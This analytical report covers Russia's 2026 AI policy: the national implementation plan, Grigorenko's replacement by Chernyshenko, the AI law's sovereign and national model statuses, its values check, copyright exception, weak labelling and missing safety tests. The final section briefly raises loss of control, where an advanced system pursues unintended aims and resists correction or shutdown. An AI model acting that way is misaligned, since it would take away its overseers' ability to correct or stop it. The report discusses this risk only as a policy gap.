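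In September 2026 Grigorenko said that more than half of Russians used domestic AI models, according to the state news site Vesti. In October he told a Digital Ministry forum that his staff had built over 40 AI services in a year. CNews reported the gain in efficiency as "double-digit" in its headline but as severalfold in the article. Neither the share of users nor the number of services is strong evidence that Russian models are competitive. OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia, so Russians may choose domestic models because they are easier to get. In June Grigorenko had told Vesti that the task was to stop discussing how wonderful AI was and start using it, especially in industry, where it made construction and manufacturing faster and cheaper. On that view, Russia can gain a good deal from AI without having the best models, which is easier to defend than the Kremlin's position.

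### The national implementation plan

The plan is the main test of that idea. Putin wants AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030, roughly 5 percent of Russia's 2024 GDP. In November 2025 he asked for a plan on generative AI, but his written instruction in January 2026 covered AI technologies in general. The instruction set the plan's period as 2027–2030, which left the government a year to write it.

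| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Putin asks the government and regional leaders for a plan |
| 3 January 2026 | He makes it a formal instruction, covering the economy, social services and public administration |
| 15 May 2026 | The AI commission reviews progress |
| 16 July 2026 | Grigorenko announces draft indicators for 19 sectors |
| 30 September 2026 | The government subcommittee's review of targets for 2027–2030 becomes public |
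| 8 October 2026 | Grigorenko expects adoption within a month |

The 19 sectors range from finance and public administration to tourism and agriculture, and Grigorenko said they covered practically the whole economy. More than 350 agencies and organisations discussed the indicators, which focus on raising profits and revenue and cutting costs, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Each indicator specifies a use of AI, a target value and the people responsible for meeting it. Grigorenko said this would let the government judge the actual effect of AI instead of counting pilot projects, the paper reported in September. There are reportedly nearly 200 targets for 20 federal bodies.

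This is a better design than the vague targets of 2019, but it still has weaknesses. Companies and ministries will find it hard to separate what AI earned them from what they would have earned anyway, and they have reasons to overstate AI's contribution. The savings also can't simply be added to GDP, because one company's lower costs can be another's lost sales. The agencies that must meet the targets also helped to set them, which can lead to targets that are too easy, as when the science ministry easily met its target for AI publications in 2024.

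On 8 October the plan was still a draft. Grigorenko told Vesti that it contained about 170 measures, listed the expected effect of each by year, and that many of the measures had already begun. He said the government had to adopt the plan before the end of 2026 because it was already drawing up budgets around it. The same report includes a forecast that large companies' spending on AI could double to 357 billion roubles in 2027. The amended strategy sets a target of 850 billion roubles of business spending in 2030. The two figures may not count the same companies, but if the forecast is right, spending would have to more than double again in three years to meet the target.

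### Grigorenko leaves and Chernyshenko returns

Grigorenko left before carrying out the plan. On 19 October the government's press service announced that he had asked to move to other work and that Putin and Mishustin had agreed. It praised him as an effective manager and said he would receive a state award, Vesti reported. The announcement gave no reason for his request. Three days later Putin relieved him of both his posts, deputy prime minister and head of the government staff, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. Irina Okladnikova took over the government staff, Kommersant reported.

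On 30 October Mishustin gave Grigorenko's digital duties to Chernyshenko, Vesti reported. They cover the digital development of public administration, the conditions for digital change in the economy and social services, and state policy on introducing and using AI. CNews described this as a return of IT and telecoms to their former overseer. If Chernyshenko has also kept research and training, one deputy prime minister again oversees all civilian AI policy. But he does not run the government staff, so he has less direct influence than Grigorenko had over ministries that fall behind.

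Grigorenko formally remained on the Kremlin's AI commission for another five weeks, until a decree published on 26 November made Chernyshenko co-chair with Oreshkin, according to Vesti. Life, a news site that the Digital Ministry helps to fund, reported that Chernyshenko also became head of the government subcommittee. At AI Journey the same day, Putin proposed extending the national strategy to 2036.

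## 2026: the AI law and what officials say about regulation and safety

In July 2026 Russia adopted its first permanent AI law. The laws of 2020 had only set up experiments. Grigorenko's office had promised in February to regulate the fields where AI mistakes could do the most harm, but the drafters removed most of those rules over the next five months. The law Putin signed mainly supports Russian developers of large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as Sberbank's GigaChat.

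### From the February promise to the July vote

Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026) describes the plan Grigorenko's office announced in early February. The rules would be "flexible" and concentrate on health care, education, the courts and public safety. The law would also settle who is liable when an algorithm makes a mistake, when AI-generated content needs a label, and which systems count as Russian. Courts would treat the use of AI in a crime as an aggravating circumstance. Most businesses would face no mandatory rules, except in critical infrastructure.

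The Digital Ministry held a public consultation from 18 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federation Council adopted Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. The early draft covered the whole AI market, divided liability in detail among the companies involved, and banned cross-border AI systems.

Businesses objected, and in May the government gave way on several points. It lifted the draft's limits on training data, and the text now had three categories of model: sovereign, national and "trusted" (National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Lawyers on the presidential council for civil legislation said that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, as the law firm Denuo reports in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

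By 22 June the drafters had cut the text to 13 articles. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that they had dropped mandatory labelling and left liability, copyright and cross-border models to later rules. Copyright provisions returned to the text before the vote, in a form that favours Russian developers.

| Subject | Plans and drafts, February to May | Law signed in July |
|---|---|---|
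| Scope | The whole AI market | Large foundation models only |
| Trusted models | A separate category | No such category |
| Liability | A detailed division among those involved | One general clause |
| Labelling | Mandatory | Optional for the person who makes the content |
| Cross-border systems | A ban | No ban, but the government may reserve some uses for Russian models |

The State Duma had the bill by 25 June and passed it in its second and third readings together on 8 July. The Federation Council, the upper house, approved it on 17 July, and the official legal portal published the signed law on 26 July. Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin said government regulations would set out the details, to save time, according to a post on the Russian technology forum linux.org.ru that quotes the government newspaper.

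The risk rules may return. The law firm Firm.One wrote in July that work was continuing on other federal laws about the safe use of AI, and gave the March draft as an example. But Denuo treats that draft as the first version of the law that parliament passed.

### What the law covers

The law defines a large foundation model as a program that performs intellectual tasks about as well as a person or better, serves many purposes, can be the basis for other software, and has at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). This threshold is low. Denuo notes that businesses already use models with 3 billion or more parameters.

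The law does not cover narrow systems, whatever they are used for. Denuo lists computer vision, recommendation systems and traditional machine learning among the exclusions. Software that only looks for tumours in scans is therefore exempt, although health care was one of the fields Grigorenko's office had singled out. On 17 July, Senator Ivan Abramov asked whether the state would support the recognition and forecasting models used in medicine, transport and industry. Grigorenko replied that the law concentrated on large foundation models as a first stage, but that the support measures under discussion would be open to Russian developers generally, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported.

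The law also allows other federal laws and presidential acts to set special conditions for AI in defence, state security, policing, emergencies, diplomacy and public safety, according to the Moscow news agency Moskva. Public safety was another of February's priorities.

### Sovereign and national models

Developers can apply for one of two statuses, which bring state support and easier access to data.

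| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian company under majority Russian control | The same |
| Development | The developer carries out every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training | The developer determines and can change the model's essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open-source licence, including entire foreign models |
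| Data centres | In Russia and owned by Russian companies | The same |
| Content | Confirmed compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |
| The Digital Ministry's example | GigaChat (Sberbank) | YandexGPT (Yandex) |

Control means more than half the votes, so a foreign partner can hold a minority stake.

The national category reflects how most Russian companies build their models. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian systems and found that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports these tests and quotes Yandex's documentation, according to which Yandex started from Qwen's trained parameters because this cut the time for a full training run to about a tenth. The article also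 reports that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, which gives Russian companies good reason to save computing power.

bne IntelliNews concludes that the law "inadvertently" admits Russia has almost no sovereign AI. That is roughly right about the number of models, though having one is more than most countries can claim. GigaChat's developers took inspiration from the published design of China's DeepSeek V3, but borrowing a design is different from starting with someone else's trained model. GigaChat also failed some fairly basic tasks in Novaya Gazeta's tests, which suggests that independence came at a cost in quality.

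### The values check

Putin set out an official list of traditional values in a November 2022 decree. The list includes patriotism, service to the fatherland, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material, as well as human rights and freedoms. Under the 2026 law, the government decides how to check a model against these values.

This will be hard to do well. A language model's answers depend on how a question is worded and can vary even when the same question is repeated, so examiners can check only a sample of them. Values such as mercy and patriotism are also open to interpretation, which gives officials wide discretion over who gets state support. The easiest way for a company to pass may be to make its model refuse political and historical questions.

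Grigorenko defended the requirement when Putin signed the law, saying "It was important for us to give Russian AI its own color," according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). He linked this to encouraging the use of Russian AI in critically important fields.

### Data and copyright

Developers of sovereign and national models can train them on data from state information systems, under a procedure that the government has to write. A copyright exception also lets them train on protected works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is publicly available without technical barriers. They may not bypass paywalls. Denuo notes that the law does not mention payment, and assumes that authors will receive nothing. Personal data law still applies in full, so developers may not train on the personal details in a web page merely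 because the page is public.

Other developers do not get this exception. The linux.org.ru post calls the arrangement unique because other countries tend to allow such training for everyone or for no one. That claim is hard to verify, but the exception does give Sberbank and Yandex an advantage, since a small company without either status may have to license texts that they can use for free.

Nikolai Zhuravlev, a deputy speaker of the Federation Council, asked for parliament to return to copyright at the next stage so that AI would not infringe authors' rights or lower the quality of creative work. Firm.One warns that state support and reserved markets could make the developers of sovereign and national models dominant, and that the anti-monopoly service could then take action against them if they refused rivals access to data.

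### Who holds the powers

The law confirms the president's power to approve the national strategy. The government coordinates the federal agencies, sets support measures, and decides where users must choose a sovereign or national model. Shadaev's Digital Ministry is the authorised body for AI, which formally gives it the lead that Reshetnikov's Economy Ministry had held in practice from 2020.

The Digital Ministry's powers are modest, however, and concern policy rather than safety inspection. According to Firm.One, they include analysing how the models develop, improving the rules, advising state bodies and devising incentives.

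The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but its provisions on sovereign and national models, labelling and developers' duties do not apply until 1 March 2027, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

### The risk rules that survived

Three duties remain, and they apply only to developers of sovereign and national models:

- take organisational and technical measures to keep the model secure;
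- write operating rules that cover its limits, conditions of use, updates and withdrawal from service;
- keep technical documentation detailed enough for someone to assess whether the model is safe to use.

None of these duties requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, let outsiders examine it or report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Russian law itself requires only one check on a model's content, the one for legality and values. The documentation could help an inspector, but the law does not say who would inspect it.

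The duties are also poorly designed for reducing risk, because they depend on whether a developer has applied for a status rather than on what the model can do. A company that doesn't want state support can release a more powerful model with fewer obligations.

The labelling rules are weaker than the February plan suggested. Labelling audio or video made with AI is voluntary, so someone making a fake video to deceive people has no reason to label it. Sites that carry user pages and advertising and have more than 500,000 Russian users a day must give users a way to add labels.

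Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software group InfoWatch, accused the law's drafters of "fundamentally ignoring security issues". She also said the law did almost nothing to protect people from automated decisions about their rights or to let them opt out of AI, and that it would cement a monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex. InfoWatch sells security software, so stricter rules might bring it business, but her description of what is missing is accurate. Her prediction that the Russian AI industry will collapse because of the law is much harder to support, given how little the law demands of developers.

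### Are there really no bans?

Grigorenko said in October that there were no bans. That was literally correct, and for most private users it probably will remain so. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, a commentary from the law firm Lidings, confirm that the law does not prohibit foreign models. (This is Ivan Tarasenko, a trainee lawyer, not the former deputy minister.)

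But from March 2027 the government can name cases in which organisations may use only sovereign or national models. The explanatory note mentions state information systems, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list could be longer. www1.ru's account of the June draft also included critical infrastructure, a legal category that in Russia covers banks, hospitals, transport and energy companies. If the government includes it, the restriction will apply to much of the private economy.

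Two things make it less strict. Systems that already use a large foundation model on 1 March 2027 can keep it until 1 September 2032, as long as they process and store their data in Russia. A Russian company can also adapt an open Chinese model and apply for national status. It would most affect users who send their data to a service abroad. They already face a legal risk, because regulators may treat this as a cross-border transfer of personal data.

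Grigorenko justified reserving state systems by telling the senators that many providers of foreign models restrict access to their services. This is a weaker reason to exclude open models that a ministry runs on its own servers, since no foreign company can switch those off.

### What the ministers say about regulation

Grigorenko gave the clearest statement of the government's approach on 17 July. When Senator Andrei Klishas asked how he would keep the coming regulations from creating unnecessary barriers, Grigorenko answered that the strategy was to move in small steps to avoid doing harm. "First the technology is born, then the rules," he said. Oksana Tarasenko took nearly the same position in 2021. This approach still works poorly for harms that appear late.

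On 29 September Grigorenko called the use of AI the main cybersecurity threat. He seems to have meant its use by attackers. His statement is hard to reconcile with waiting for the technology to develop before writing the rules, because by his own account the threat already existed.

On 8 October he said he wanted an international approach to regulation. Countries have so far mostly made their own rules. The OECD counts more than 80 legal acts on AI worldwide, according to Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026). Russia's law makes agreement harder in one respect, because other governments are unlikely to accept a test of Russian values. They could still agree on how to test models for dangerous capabilities or share incident reports, but Russia would first have to require such tests and reports at home.

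Shadaev was less visible in this debate than his ministry's new role would suggest. Roman Kuznetsov, a ministry representative, gave senators in the Federation Council the examples of GigaChat and YandexGPT. In an earlier remark that Vesti cited in November, Reshetnikov said that AI was already bringing businesses a profit and that the question of capitalisation concerned the developers. Neither minister took a prominent public position on liability, labelling or foreign models.

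### Putin at AI Journey, 26 November 2026

Putin spoke more than his ministers about what AI can now do. He told the conference that AI had reached "a qualitatively different level of autonomy", RIA Novosti reported. He said foundation models had only answered users' requests a couple of years earlier, but were now becoming the brain of AI agents that plan their work, connect to other devices, analyse the information stored on them, and find and correct their own mistakes.

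This description is accurate. Based on it, Putin called for protecting critical infrastructure from AI incidents and said Russia must not be cut off from the technology, according to Vedomosti. He also wanted Russia to control the safety and behaviour of its own models, and said that people's tasks should be kept separate from AI's.

His other proposals were meant to spread AI faster. Vedomosti reported that they included public-private partnerships to build data centres quickly and a smartphone screen where users would choose an AI app. Putin also said that everyone would have to learn to work with AI, and that it could help Russia cope with its limited population. Seeing AI partly as an answer to a labour shortage may explain why he is less worried about lost jobs than politicians elsewhere.

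The proposal to renew the national strategy to 2036 followed the same reasoning. Putin said that to be among the leaders, Russia had to do more than build advanced systems and make people and autonomous systems work together as harmoniously as possible. He asked for an updated strategy "in this logic" and a national action plan, and said that management, production, the economy and social services would all have to change to fit (Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, "Putin proposed updating Russia's AI strategy to 2036"). The new date matches the longer horizon of the national development goals that Putin set in May 2024. Izvestia reported that he also said, four months after signing the AI law, that legal regulation needed improving.

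### Safety, security and loss of control

Russian uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security, which affects how people read the law. Pepeliaev Group interprets the duty to keep documentation as being about whether a model is safe to use, while Denuo interprets it as being about information security. Officials mainly use the word to mean protection against cyberattacks, dependence on foreign suppliers, and content that conflicts with Russian law or values.

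Many AI researchers also worry about losing control of advanced AI, where a highly capable system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot correct it or shut it down. This could happen even with a system that is built entirely in Russia, secure against hackers and patriotic in its answers.

Putin came closest to discussing loss of control over AI in November, when he mentioned AI's growing autonomy and control over models' behaviour in the same speech. But his remarks on incidents and infrastructure could equally refer to sabotage or ordinary malfunctions, and he did not discuss systems that resist correction. The ministers' reported statements in 2026 did not address that risk either. The voluntary ethics code of 2021 went a little further by including a clause on threats from general AI. The AI commission's mandate on risks is broad enough to include loss of control,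 if its members choose to address it.

The control over a model's parameters that Putin asked for in April would not solve the problem. Developers everywhere can change their own models' parameters, yet they still struggle to predict how those models will behave in new situations. Starting from a Chinese model makes this harder, because the Russian developer did not see how training shaped the original's behavior. Unless the government's later rules add a test, a developer could obtain sovereign status without anyone checking that its model stops when instructed.
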